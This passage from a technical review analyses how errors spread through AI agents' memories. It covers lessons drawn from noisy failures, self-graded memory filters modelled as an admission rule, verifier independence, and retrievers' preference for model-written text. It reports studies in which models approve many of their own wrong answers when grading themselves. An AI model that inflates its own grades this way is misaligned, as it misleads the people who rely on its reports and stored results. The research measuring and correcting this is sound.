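In one experiment, an agent chose the better tool, but the tool failed because of a temporary error. A model then wrote a lesson from that run. A new session of the same model read the log, the previous result and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run. Across 11 models, the new sessions chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson. Every observation in the lesson was already in the rest of the context, so an ideal reader would have ignored it.

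The lesson raised the rate of bad choices by about 4 percentage points when the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events, and by about 18 points when it didn't. Switching tools is easier to defend without that statement, because a recent failure might mean that the tool is broken.

Six of the 11 models showed a clear effect. After reading its own lesson, Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39% of the time, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. In three printed examples where the lesson changed the choice, the lesson was to switch tools after an error within a run, and the model reading it applied it to the first choice of the next run.

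Lessons from lucky successes had almost no effect. After the worse tool happened to succeed, models chose it again 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note. This is only mildly reassuring for the shop, whose third lesson came from a lucky recovery, because the models in the experiment had a long log showing that the other tool was better. The shop's agent had no comparable record of restarting databases.

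The wording of the instruction for writing lessons may explain part of the difference. After a failure, the model had to work out why the run had failed and how to prevent that, which implies that something was wrong with the decision. Adding a note to judge the decision by what was known beforehand cut bad choices from 11.6% to 7.5%. A neutral instruction that allowed the model to write that nothing needed to change cut them to 3.1%. Neither change made much difference for Mistral Large 4. Every failure in the experiment was noise, so the results don't rule out that these instructions would also stop a model from learning that a tool has really broken.

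The experiment stopped after one choice. Over a longer period, an agent that abandoned the better tool would stop collecting evidence about it, which could make the mistake harder to correct.

### Ten rounds of storing and relearning

Testing whether stored errors reproduce requires repeated rounds of acting and storing. Wang and colleagues ran ten rounds with four memory designs. In each round, an agent attempted 50 training tasks and updated its memory. The researchers then froze the memory and tested the agent on separate tasks. The benchmarks were ALFWorld (household chores), WebShop (simulated shopping), and ScienceWorld (elementary science tasks in a text world).

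Of the four designs, one stores raw records, one stores lessons, and one stores both. The fourth, "Anti-Persistence", stores raw records, writes new guidance from them for each task, and then discards the guidance. Before a task, it looks up what worked on similar tasks and chooses how to use the retrieved records. It can show them unchanged, extract useful actions from successful runs, draw up a plan from those runs, or turn failed runs into warnings. It favours the approach with the best past results, but adds a bonus for rarely tried approaches and a small penalty for the extra model call. Afterwards, it stores the new record, the approach it used, and how well that approach worked.

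The table shows success rates after the tenth round, averaged over three runs.

| Model and benchmark | No memory | Raw records | Lessons | Both | Guidance discarded after use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 29.3 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 33.3 | 54.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 33.3 | 45.3 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 46.3 |
| Llama-4-Scout, ScienceWorld | 9.4 | 20.0 | 18.9 | 7.2 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 70.4 | 84.4 | 84.7 | 81.9 | 96.0 |
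| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 36.0 | 50.7 | 38.3 | 47.0 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ScienceWorld | 27.2 | 43.8 | 34.0 | 36.3 | 52.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B, ALFWorld | 72.7 | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B, WebShop | 43.3 | 48.0 | 45.3 | 51.3 | 53.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B, ScienceWorld | 44.2 | 51.7 | 46.7 | 56.3 | 54.1 |

The discarding design averaged 59.9%, compared with 53.5% for raw records and about 49% for each design that kept lessons. With Gemma, however, keeping both records and lessons did better on ScienceWorld, and Reflexion, an older method in which an agent writes reflections on its attempts, did better on ALFWorld, reaching 98.0%. Both margins are smaller than the variation between runs.

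The designs differ in several ways, so a narrower comparison is more informative. It used agents that wrote guidance for each task and changed only whether they discarded it or stored it for later retrieval. Storing it cut Llama's success rate on ALFWorld from 54.7% to 26.7%, slightly below its result with no memory. Qwen lost only 3.3 points on the same benchmark. Propagation alone could explain these losses, because the agents could reuse the stored guidance directly.

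For reproduction, Wang and colleagues divide the risk each time an agent writes a lesson into three probabilities. Let $q$ be the chance that the records it draws on come from runs with a harmful lesson in context. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that the new lesson is then harmful too, and $\eta$ the chance that the memory accepts it. The probability of storing a harmful lesson with a harmful parent is

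$$q \times \alpha \times \eta$$

Discarding guidance makes $\eta$ zero, but temporary guidance could still carry an error from old records into the next one. The formula covers a single step, so it can't show whether harmful lessons multiply or die out over many rounds.

The researchers then checked their logs to see whether harmful lessons led to more harmful lessons. They flagged a lesson as harmful if the success rate on test tasks was at least five percentage points lower when the lesson was retrieved than when it wasn't. In most of the six settings, lessons with a flagged parent were flagged more often than other lessons, by up to 55 percentage points.

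Hard tasks could create the same pattern without any inherited error. A lesson about a hard kind of task mostly appears in runs that fail, so it is flagged. New lessons from those runs concern the same kind of task, so they are flagged too. Wang and colleagues did not check whether parent and descendant lessons contained the same mistake, and they present the pattern as an association, not as proof of cause. Lessons could plausibly pass on their mistakes, but this study does not establish how often that happens.

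A replacement test would be more convincing, provided the experimenter deleted both the wrong and the correct lesson after the runs and compared what the agent then inferred from the remaining records. Wang and colleagues did only the first part. They ran the same 30 app-based tasks with correct rules, wrong rules and no rules, but did not examine what lessons those runs would have produced. The agent succeeded on 40% of tasks with correct rules, 23% with no rules and 20% with wrong rules. Compared with having no rules, that is about five more tasks completed with correct rules and about one fewer with wrong rules.

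Vetting lessons before storage had mixed effects. When GPT-5.5 screened each new lesson, Qwen's success rate on WebShop with a lessons-only memory rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But permanently adding the approved lessons to the discarding design lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%. A lesson can evidently pass a check and still do harm, perhaps because it suits the task it came from better than the one it is retrieved for.

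### A false claim that survives rewriting

Some agents keep one running summary instead of separate items, and rewrite it after every action. Each new version starts from the old one, so an error can persist without a search ever retrieving it. In *KEEPER*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) followed two false claims through a single run of a small model in a simulated home.

According to the summary, the agent was in the bathroom and a metal pot contained an unknown substance. The next observation placed the agent in the kitchen and listed the pot as empty. The model corrected the location in the new summary but kept the claim about the pot. It repeated that claim through several more updates, although the observations kept listing the pot as empty. The model then made the claim vague and dropped it without correcting it. Later, the location was wrong again.

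Choi and colleagues chose this run after the fact, so it shows what can happen but not how often. It still reveals a gap in the urn model, which assumes that an agent either follows its notes or looks at the evidence. In this run, the agent had both the evidence and the false claim in its context, and it kept the claim.

### The order of tasks

If early experience matters, an agent's performance may depend on the order of its tasks. *PATH-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four memory systems on the same 50 tasks in two orders. The system with the best average performance in one order had the worst in the other. With only two orders and three runs of each, some of that change could be due to chance.

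Their main experiment controlled the order of tasks more carefully. For every pair among 120 tasks, they measured whether showing a model one task as a worked example raised or lowered its success on the other. They then chose a test task and built a sequence of 100 other tasks, of which either 70% were helpful to the test task or 70% were harmful. The agent was given the test task repeatedly during the sequence but never stored it. The harmful tasks were poor examples for this test task rather than errors.

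On programming tasks, all eight memory systems scored lower at the end of the mostly harmful sequences than they had after a short helpful warm-up. One system lost 14.3 points and another lost 0.8. Five of the eight also fell below their warm-up level even in the mostly helpful sequences.

A shorter experiment alternated the test task with blocks of five helpful or five harmful tasks. When a helpful block followed a harmful one, seven of the eight systems recovered at the next test. When a harmful block followed a helpful one, five of the eight lost part of their earlier gain. Recent experience mattered more than early experience, which suggests path dependence that fades rather than lock-in. But the researchers had chosen the later tasks because they helped, and the memories held very little. Based on the urn model, a memory with hundreds of similar records would probably recover more slowly.

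Yang and colleagues also tried a filter that checks each retrieved item against the current task and passes it on in full, as a short summary, or not at all. It reduced forgetting in all 12 conditions they tested. But it lowered one system's average success on programming by 2 to 3 points, so it probably screened out some useful experience.

### When stored experience helps

Memory improved performance in most of these experiments. In the ten-round study, the three designs that kept records, lessons or both beat the same model without memory in 26 of 27 comparisons. The exception was Llama on ScienceWorld with both records and lessons. Errors in memory usually reduced the benefit but did not cancel it.

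A stored item helps most when it is correct, is still current, and supplies something the agent would otherwise have to guess. The calendar and task-list experiment meets all three conditions when the documentation is incomplete and nothing has changed. In that case, experience raised success from 63% to 100%.

In *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show that outdated records of successful runs can make an agent fail tasks it would otherwise complete. They tested Qwen2.5-14B on 134 ALFWorld tasks. It completed 72.4% of them with no stored runs, 79.9% when given ten fresh successful runs before each task, and 20.1% when the ten runs were recorded in an older command format. Translating the old commands into the current format changed 19 of 877 lines and raised success to 82.1%. Cutting the old records to about an eighth of their length without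 translating them raised it only to 23.1%, so the outdated commands caused most of the damage, not the amount of text.

Results also depend on which model writes the lessons. In Wang and colleagues' tests on ALFWorld, ExpeL, a method that extracts lessons from successes and failures, lowered Llama's score from 29.3% to 7.2% but raised Qwen's from 70.4% to 88.0% and Gemma's from 72.7% to 96.7%.

The best form of memory depends on the task. In PATH-Bench's mostly helpful sequences, a system that stores reusable skills raised average success on programming from 70.2% to 73.9% but did slightly worse than no memory on tasks with several turns of tool use. A system that stores general rules about cause and effect gained 3.5 points on tool use but lost 1.3 on programming.

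Condensing a record can also remove what made it useful. Li and colleagues tested travel planning, where an early choice, such as a hotel, limits what the rest of the budget can cover. Giving a larger Qwen model complete records of past runs raised its success rate from 0.3% to 11.3%, while giving it a condensed version raised the rate only to 6.4%.

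## When an agent grades what it stores

Few agents store everything they produce. Usually the agent or another model first judges whether the work succeeded, because no correct answer is available to check it against. In tests by Xiong and colleagues, storing only approved work helped the health-records agent and hurt the driving agent, compared with storing nothing new. The number of errors in memory depends on how many the judge lets through and how likely those errors are to cause new ones.

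### The admission rule

Let $x$ be the contaminated share of the memory, and let $p(x)$ be the chance that the agent's next candidate for storage is wrong. A filter admits a fraction $A$ of wrong candidates and a fraction $T$ of right ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, it admits $1000\,A\,p(x)$ wrong items and $1000\,T(1-p(x))$ right ones. The memory grows only when the filter admits something, so the next stored item is wrong with probability

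$$q(x) = \frac{A\,p(x)}{A\,p(x) + T\,(1-p(x))}$$

This is the urn function of a filtered memory. It is easier to read as odds:

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{A}{T}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The filter multiplies the odds that a stored item is wrong by $A/T$, where $A$ is the share of wrong items it accepts and $T$ is the share of right items it accepts. A filter that rejects half of each shrinks the memory but leaves the error rate unchanged. Making the filter stricter helps only if it removes a larger share of the remaining wrong items than of the remaining right ones.

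Franchini works through an example with $p(x) = 0.08 + 0.75x$, in which the agent errs 8% of the time with a clean memory and 83% of the time with a wholly wrong one. Without a filter, the equilibrium is where $x = 0.08 + 0.75x$, which gives 0.32. Now add a filter with $A = 0.2$ and $T = 0.9$. Of 1,000 candidates produced at a contaminated share of 32%, it admits 64 of the 320 wrong ones and 612 of the 680 right ones, so only 9.5% of the new items are wrong and the share falls. For any straight line $p(x) = a + bx$, the equilibria solve

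$$b(A-T)\,x^2 + \left[\,T + a(A-T) - bA\,\right]x - aA = 0$$

which gives about 0.023 here.

The filter also speeds up recovery from a bad start. Without it, the gap between the memory's current share of wrong entries and 0.32 is divided by the fourth root of the factor by which the memory grows. A memory that starts 90% wrong is therefore still about 50% wrong after growing a hundredfold ($0.32 + 0.58/100^{0.25} \approx 0.50$).

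| A memory that starts 90% wrong | No filter | $A = 0.2$, $T = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Share it eventually approaches | 0.32 | 0.023 |
| Share after growing a hundredfold | about 0.50 | about 0.05 |
| Growth before half the items are right | about 108 times | about 2.5 times |

If the memory began with 100 items, the unfiltered agent would need to add roughly 10,700 more before half were right. The filtered agent would need to add about 150, which its filter would select from just over 300 candidates.

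### How often models approve their own mistakes

Franchini's rates are illustrative, but Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) measured real ones in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*. They had three models answer factual questions and grade their own answers without seeing the correct ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 31% of its own wrong answers, GPT-5.4 approved 41% and GPT-5.4-mini 54%. They established the correct answers somewhat differently for different models, so the figures can't be used to rank the models.

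An agent can also store everything and attach the grade as a score. The score then matters in two ways. The first, which Asadolahi and colleagues call the retrieval channel, is that the agent prefers memories with high scores. Suppose it picks a memory with score $Q$ with probability proportional to $e^{Q/\theta}$, where a smaller $\theta$ means a stronger preference. Suppose also that $\theta = 0.5$, that there are equal numbers of right and wrong memories, and that each right one scores 1. If an accurate grader gives the wrong memories 0, they make up 12% of what the agent retrieves. If a lenient grader gives them 1 as well, they make up 50%, about four times the share. When wrong memories are rare, lenient grading can multiply their share by a factor approaching $e^{2}$, or 7.4.

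The other is the trust channel, which works even when the agent retrieves memories purely by similarity. The agent sees each memory's grade and relies more on memories with good grades. If it gives a memory marked correct three times the weight of one marked wrong, then marking a wrong memory correct triples its influence, even though the agent retrieves it no more often.

### Measuring the loop

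Asadolahi and colleagues then ran an agent through the 1,534 questions of BIRD, which tests how well a model turns questions into database queries. For each question, the agent retrieved the four most similar earlier attempts and their grades, planned a query, wrote it, graded the result and stored the attempt. The same model did every step. An attempt counted as trusted if the agent graded it as correct.

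All the numbers needed for the admission rule come from the agent's records. The agent approved 76% of its wrong queries and 90% of its right ones, rates the researchers call its leniency and sensitivity. It erred on 32% of questions when none of the four retrieved attempts was both wrong and trusted, and on 61% when all four were. A straight line fitted to all the questions has a slope of 0.38, which the researchers call the coupling between memory and behaviour.

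Their model of the loop uses the same admission rule with different letters, and its equilibrium equation is the quadratic above. With $p(x) = 0.32 + 0.38x$, $A = 0.76$ and $T = 0.90$, it predicts a contaminated share of 0.45 among trusted attempts, and the researchers observed 0.42. Self-grading barely filters, since it multiplies the odds of an error by 0.84. A grader that approved everything would have led to a share of 0.52.

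If memory had no effect on the agent's errors and they stayed at 32%, the same grader would leave only 28% of the trusted answers wrong. Asadolahi and colleagues conclude that feedback makes the contamination 1.6 times as high. But 32% is the error rate of an agent that reads only clean memories. An agent with no memory erred on 47.6% of the questions. If it graded itself with the same leniency and sensitivity, 43% of its trusted answers would be wrong, which is about what the researchers observed with memory. The feedback loop therefore produces much more contamination than perfect memories would, but no more than if the agent had never read its memory.

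The match between 0.45 and 0.42 is also a weak test of the model, because all the inputs come from the run whose result they predict. The agent's overall error rate of 46% and the two approval rates are enough to produce a contaminated share of 0.42, whatever caused the errors.

Some of the coupling may come from the difficulty of the questions rather than from the agent reading wrong attempts. Questions about a confusing database tend to go wrong, and the most similar earlier attempts are often about the same database, so they tend to be wrong too. Asadolahi and colleagues checked this by splitting the questions into three levels of difficulty, and the slope stayed between 0.32 and 0.40 within each. But when they counted the eight most similar attempts instead of four, the slope rose to 0.44, although the agent had read only four. Attempts it never read can't have misled it, which suggests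 that some of the slope comes from differences in difficulty that three coarse levels miss.

### A higher error rate or lock-in

If we take the numbers at face value, the feedback settles at one level. The slope of $q$ at the equilibrium is about 0.38 (its closeness to the coupling is a coincidence). Because the slope is well below 1, the equilibrium is attracting, and a small deviation from it halves each time the trusted memory grows about threefold. The effect of a bad start would therefore fade rather than lock in.

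Asadolahi and colleagues also place their agent in this stable regime, but they claim that beyond some critical coupling, the loop would become unstable and reach full corruption, where every memory is wrong. To stay there, the agent would also have to get every answer wrong. If it still got some right, the filter would admit some of them and the share of wrong memories would fall. With a base error rate of 0.32, the coupling would have to be at least 0.68 for the error rate to reach 1. The measured error rate with four wrong memories was 0.61, and at that rate only 57% of the next trusted items would be wrong.

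The quadratic also rules out a second attracting equilibrium if an agent sometimes errs with a clean memory, sometimes succeeds with a wholly wrong one, and has an error rate that rises linearly between the two. The left side of the equation then has opposite signs at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, so for any fixed $A$ and $T$, exactly one equilibrium lies between them, and it is attracting. With the BIRD agent's grader, raising the coupling to 0.6 would move the equilibrium to 0.72, and raising it to 0.68 would move the equilibrium to 1, but there would never be two attracting equilibria at once.

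Lock-in is possible if a model's error rate doesn't rise in a straight line with the share of false records in its context. Chen and colleagues gave five models a store of ten records about an invented company, nine of which contained the same wrong figure. At each of 150 steps, the model read eight records picked at random, answered a question about the figure and added its answer to the store. Of 220 runs, 173 ended with more than half the records false, 39 ended with less than 31% false, and eight ended in between. In each of two runs of Gemma 3 27B, seven of the first eight records the model read were false. It then wrote the true figure in one run, which ended with 7% of the records false, and the false figure in the other, which ended with 99% false. The two runs used different companies, so they aren't exact replicates, but the model had no prior knowledge of either company.

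That result depends on how the agent retrieves records. Similarity search kept returning nearly the same eight records. With it, stores that began 10% false ended mostly false in only 3% of runs, compared with 53% under random retrieval, and stores that began 90% false ended mostly false in every run. The outcome under similarity search therefore depends more on the store's initial contents and less on chance.

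A filter can also create lock-in if it admits candidates according to whether they agree with the memory. $A$ then rises with contamination and $T$ falls. Suppose Franchini's agent, which has a single equilibrium at 0.32 without a filter, now picks three stored items at random and admits a candidate only if most of them agree with it. $A$ is then the chance of a wrong majority, $3x^2 - 2x^3$, and $T$ is $1 - A$. With this filter, there are attracting equilibria at 0 and 1, with a tipping point at about 0.54. The memory tends to become entirely right if it starts 40% wrong, but entirely wrong if it starts 60% wrong. Without the filter, a memory that started 60% wrong would have drifted down to 32%.

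Chen and colleagues found a similar result when they added a gate that required agreement with the majority of the store. The gate helped or made no difference when the store began mostly right, but when the store began mostly false, it admitted the falsehood and rejected corrections, and every model ended with about 99% false records.

*ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026) tests a gate that prompts a model five times to rate how strongly the available context supports a new fact, and stores the fact if the average score is at least 0.7. Zhang and Li offered the gate equal numbers of right and wrong facts. On short synthetic texts, 1.2% of the facts it admitted were wrong. On two sets of real conversations, 34.1% and 36.7% were wrong. The gate admitted 58% and 93% of the right facts in those two sets, which implies that it also admitted about 30% and 54% of the wrong ones. For the real conversations,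 the context was the agent's memory, where Zhang and Li had put the correct facts beforehand. The gate could do worse with a memory that already contained the errors.

### Why a second opinion adds little

A second judge can help correct lenient self-grading if its mistakes differ from the agent's. If a judge with the same approval rates as the BIRD agent checks everything the agent approves, and the two make mistakes independently, $A$ falls from 0.76 to 0.58 and $T$ from 0.90 to 0.81, so $A/T$ improves from 0.84 to 0.71. If both misjudge the same answers, $A$ stays at 0.76 and the second judge doesn't help.

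Asadolahi and colleagues turn this into a general requirement. Let $b$ be the error in the agent's own grade, meaning the grade minus the truth, and let $\nu$ be the verifier's error. Split the verifier's error into a part that follows the agent's and a part that doesn't, $\nu = \beta b + \eta$. Then move each stored score part of the way towards the verifier's. With the best choice of step, the fraction of the variance in $b$ that this removes is

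$$\frac{(1-\beta)^2\operatorname{Var}(b)}{(1-\beta)^2\operatorname{Var}(b)+\operatorname{Var}(\eta)}$$

If the unrelated part $\eta$ has a quarter of the variance of $b$, a verifier with $\beta = 0$ removes 80% of the variance, one with $\beta = 0.5$ removes 50%, and one with $\beta = 0.9$ removes 4%. At $\beta = 1$ or above, any correction makes the scores worse. A verifier has to track the truth and make errors that are independent of those already in the grades.

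The researchers tested several verifiers on 300 answers by Claude Haiku 4.5. The model had graded 144 of its answers as correct, but only 15 of those were. The last column shows how well the stored scores correlated with the truth after the researchers lowered the scores that each verifier disputed. Before this correction, the correlation was 0.22.

| Verifier | Its errors' correlation with Haiku's grading errors | Its scores' correlation with the truth | Stored scores' correlation with the truth afterwards |
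|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, answering repeatedly | −0.03 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.11 | −0.04 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Average of the three GPT models | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Verifier that reads retrieved evidence | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

GPT-5.4's grades matched the truth more closely than those of its smaller versions, but it also tended to approve the answers that Haiku had wrongly approved. Averaging the three GPT models didn't help, because averaging cancels only the errors that differ. Repeated answers from Haiku had nearly independent errors but contained little information about the truth. Rescaling the grades can't work either, because it can't separate a right answer from a wrong one with the same grade.

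Using a verifier with retrieved evidence, the researchers marked down 123 of the 144 trusted answers, and all 123 were wrong. Of the remaining 21, 15 were right. A random choice of 123 would have included about 13 of those 15. The difference is large, but nine out of ten trusted answers in this memory were wrong, and finding evidence about a factual question is close to looking up the answer, which isn't possible in many agent tasks.

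Panels of judges show the same weakness outside agent memory. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. For $k$ judges with average correlation $\phi$, the number of independent votes that would carry as much information is

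$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\phi}$$

which is 2.2 for this panel. However many similar judges the panel added, it could not exceed about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%, although nine independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Established methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap. Some of these items divide people as well, so an "error" here can mean siding with the minority on an ambiguous sentence.

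Two reviewers can make nearly independent mistakes, though. *Beyond Self-Reflection* proposes a method in which agents built on two different models each attempt a task twice, a third model suggests lessons from the four runs, and the two agents vote separately on each lesson. A lesson goes into memory only if both approve. Among human-labelled lessons from customer-service tasks, one reviewer approved 40% of the wrong lessons and the other 32%. If their mistakes were independent, both would approve about 13% of the wrong lessons, and they actually both approved 12%. Both approved 82% of the right lessons. A fifth of the candidates were wrong, so about 3.5% of the lessons stored in memory would be wrong, which matches the reported precision of 96.5%.

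A likely reason for the better result is that the reviewers read the task's rules, all four runs and the tools' responses, which contradicted many of the wrong lessons. Haiku's judges mostly had to rely on their memory of the facts, and models trained on similar text tend to misremember the same facts.

An agent can also get independent evidence by testing a lesson before storing it. In *When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), each lesson must include when it applies, what the agent should do differently and what result to expect. The agent then uses the lesson temporarily on three sets of tasks: some where the lesson should help, some that look similar but where it shouldn't apply, and some that the agent already solves. A program checks the results. The agent stores the lesson only if it helps enough on the first set and does little harm on the other two. If a lesson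 is too broad, the agent gets one chance to narrow it. Of the lessons stored this way, 3.6% were harmful. The method suits tasks with results that a program can check, and it requires extra runs for every lesson.

### What better grades are worth

Asadolahi and colleagues also tested whether better grades improve the BIRD agent's work. For this test, they used a program instead of the verifier with retrieved evidence. The program ran each query and flagged any that failed, timed out, gave different results on a second run, returned nothing for a question that expected an answer, or searched for a name or phrase that wasn't in the question. It then changed the grade of each flagged attempt from right to wrong and left everything else in memory alone.

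Such checks miss many errors because a wrong query often runs without failing. But 90% of the attempts they flagged were wrong, compared with about 46% of all attempts. If demoting a correct memory does as much harm as demoting a wrong one does good, demoting flagged memories helps overall whenever more than half of them are wrong.

The agent answered 56.9% of questions correctly with the corrected grades and 54.0% with its own, averaged over two orderings of the questions. The gain was 1.9 percentage points in one ordering and 3.9 in the other. The two versions of the agent differed only in the grades attached to their memories, so this comparison is better evidence of harm from trusting wrong memories than the fitted slope is.

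Without memory, the same agent scored 52.4%, so even self-graded memory was better than none. This is plausibly because an average of 34% of the retrieved attempts were wrong but trusted, below the 41% at which the fitted line predicts that memory stops helping. With no such attempts, the line predicts 68% correct answers, though that figure is probably too high if hard questions account for part of the slope.

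*Beyond Self-Reflection* reports the same ordering on customer-service tasks. Without memory, an agent succeeded on 76.4% of tasks. It succeeded on 79.0% with lessons from runs it had judged itself, and on 86.6% with lessons that both reviewers had approved. Some of that last gain comes from having more runs to learn from, since the agent reached 82.3% with lessons from four runs of a single model and no reviewers. The agent was also repeating the tasks its lessons came from, which makes a stored lesson more likely to fit.

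## Search over collections that contain model-written text

The shop's agent can demote or delete a note in its own memory once the note is found to be wrong, but it can't do that to a web page. A shared collection such as the web has many writers, and a search engine's ranking determines which few pages each reader gets. An agent may publish a wrong diagnosis and never read it again, while thousands of other agents read it. Even if the owner takes the page down, the pages that other systems wrote from it stay up.

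Ranking also makes the overall share of model-written text a poor guide to what an agent reads. A search over a collection that is 99.9% human-written can still return five model-written pages if they match the question best.

### Ten rounds of published answers

In *Spiral of Silence*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) ran an early controlled simulation of this loop. They started with human-written documents and 200 questions from each of four factual question sets. Five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and a version of Llama 2, first answered every question without searching. The researchers removed phrases such as "As an AI language model" before adding the answers to the collection. In each later round, the models answered again using five documents retrieved for each question, and the researchers added the new answers in the same way. Each round added 4,000 documents, so by the tenth the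 search covered 50 model-written documents per question.

They compared ten search methods. One was BM25, which scores a document by the words it shares with the question, giving rare words more weight. Three were neural retrievers, which compare vectors. The other six added a second model that re-ranked the first results.

Search usually improved at first. Adding the first batch of model answers to the collection raised the share of TriviaQA questions with a correct answer in BM25's top five results from 62.5% to 82%, though for the neural retriever BGE on Natural Questions the share fell from 77% to 73%. Over the following rounds, this measure declined for most methods, by an average of 21% on Natural Questions and 19% on PopQA, but the accuracy of the models' answers barely changed.

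The reason is that search lost correct documents mainly for questions the models were already getting wrong. In the early rounds, these questions often still had a correct document in their top five results, but by the tenth round they almost never did. For questions the models got right, nearly all of the top five were correct by then. Eventually, fewer than 1% of questions switched between right and wrong answers from one round to the next.

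By the end of the simulation, human-written text made up less than 10% of the top 50 results in every question set. That figure exaggerates the effect of ranking, because there were 50 model-written documents per question, enough to fill the top 50, and no human wrote anything new during the simulation. The wording of the top five results also became more similar.

Frozen answers don't establish lock-in, since a model that doesn't know a fact may get it wrong in every run. Chen and colleagues came closer to the replacement test in a further experiment, where they swapped the first batch of answers for documents that models had written to support a randomly chosen false answer. On Natural Questions and PopQA, the pipeline then gave the planted answer more often than the correct one. Over the rounds, correct answers became slightly more common and false ones slightly less common. The early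 documents still mattered after ten rounds, but these results fit slow recovery as well as they fit lock-in.

In a version where the models grew stronger over the rounds, human-written text still fell from 78% to 6% of BM25's top five results, while accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 29.5% to 33.7%.

The simulation combines three effects that are easy to confuse. Displacement occurs when human-written pages lose their places in the search results, which can happen even if every page that replaces them is correct. An error spreads when a false claim reaches more pages and answers, and human writers can spread one without a model. False corroboration occurs when pages seem to confirm one another but all took the claim from the same source.

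### Do retrievers prefer model-written text?

One possible cause of displacement is source bias, the tendency of some neural retrievers to rank model-written text above human text with a similar meaning. Dai, Zhou and colleagues tested for this bias in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* (2023). They had Llama 2 rewrite every passage in two collections, one of scientific abstracts and one of Wikipedia text, then searched the originals and rewrites together. Human judges checked 50 pairs from each collection and found the two versions equally relevant in at least 98% of cases.

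All four neural retrievers favoured the rewrites, while BM25 favoured the human-written originals. Re-ranking strengthened the preference for rewrites. The gap was largest for the top result. On the scientific abstracts, the retriever ANCE scored 15.3 for originals and 24.7 for rewrites when only the top result counted, compared with 32.7 for originals and 37.7 for rewrites when the top five counted. The bias will therefore affect a pipeline that reads five results less than one that reads a single result.

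All four retrievers had been trained on MS MARCO, a large set of queries paired with passages that people marked as relevant. In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl (2026) repeated the comparison with retrievers that had not yet been trained on labelled pairs. The table combines results from both studies. Each figure is roughly the percentage of questions whose top result was a relevant passage of that kind.

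| Search method | Abstracts: human | Abstracts: rewritten | Wikipedia: human | Wikipedia: rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 26.7 | 21.0 | 7.2 | 6.1 |
| ANCE | 15.3 | 24.7 | 22.2 | 29.1 |
| Contriever, before labelled training | 27.7 | 22.7 | 23.5 | 19.6 |
| Contriever, after | 24.0 | 31.0 | 25.9 | 32.5 |
| E5, before labelled training | 5.3 | 20.3 | 33.2 | 19.7 |
| E5, after | 26.0 | 32.7 | 26.1 | 35.1 |

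Contriever switched from favouring human text to favouring rewrites. E5 at first favoured human text in one collection and rewrites in the other, but ended up favouring rewrites in both.

In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern across 14 datasets. The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured model-written text in all 70 comparisons, though some differences were not statistically significant. Five general-purpose retrievers and three not trained on labelled data had mixed preferences.

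Researchers disagree about what the retrievers respond to. Dai and colleagues pointed to perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model, which is low for model-written text. *Perplexity Trap* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) had a model rewrite the same passages at different temperatures, and the more predictable versions tended to get higher relevance scores. This is fairly good evidence for the perplexity explanation, because a model wrote all the versions, so the difference in scores can't come from whether a human or a model wrote them.

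Their statistical estimate of perplexity's effect is less convincing. It uses authorship to isolate perplexity, which amounts to computing

$$\frac{\text{average score of model text} - \text{average score of human text}}{\text{average perplexity of model text} - \text{average perplexity of human text}}$$

This estimate attributes the whole difference in scores to perplexity, assuming that nothing else about model-written text affects its rank. Even so, it was statistically significant in the expected direction in only 10 of 18 tests. Xion and Nejdl measured perplexity with the retriever's own network and found that perplexity agreed with relevance little better than chance.

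Huang and colleagues suggest that retrievers learn to prefer model-written text from their training data. In MS MARCO, the passages marked relevant are on average more fluent than the rest and use slightly more specific words. Model-written text shares both traits, so a retriever that learns them as shortcuts to relevance will favour it. The correlations between these traits and the retrievers' scores were tiny, at most 0.033 in absolute value, so fluency and word choice can explain only part of the preference.

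### Displacement without source bias

Source bias probably explains little of the displacement in *Spiral of Silence*. BM25 favoured the human originals in Dai and colleagues' test, yet in *Spiral of Silence* model answers still displaced human text from its results when the models grew stronger. BGE showed mixed preferences in Huang and colleagues' comparison, but model answers took 81% to 86% of its top five results after the first batch. A more likely cause is that the models wrote their documents to answer the exact questions being searched, while none of the human documents in the collection were written for those questions.

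Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, show that model-written text can displace web pages in search results with almost no loss of answer accuracy. For each of 1,000 questions, they collected ten web pages through Google, had GPT-5 nano write 20 articles that each blended several of those pages, and added the articles one at a time. With all 20 in place, model text made up 67% of the pages and 81% of BM25's top ten. Answer accuracy went from 68.2% to 67.7%, so monitoring accuracy alone would not have revealed the change. The instructions for writing the articles asked for distinctive keywords from the original pages, which could raise their BM25 ranking whether a model or a person wrote them.

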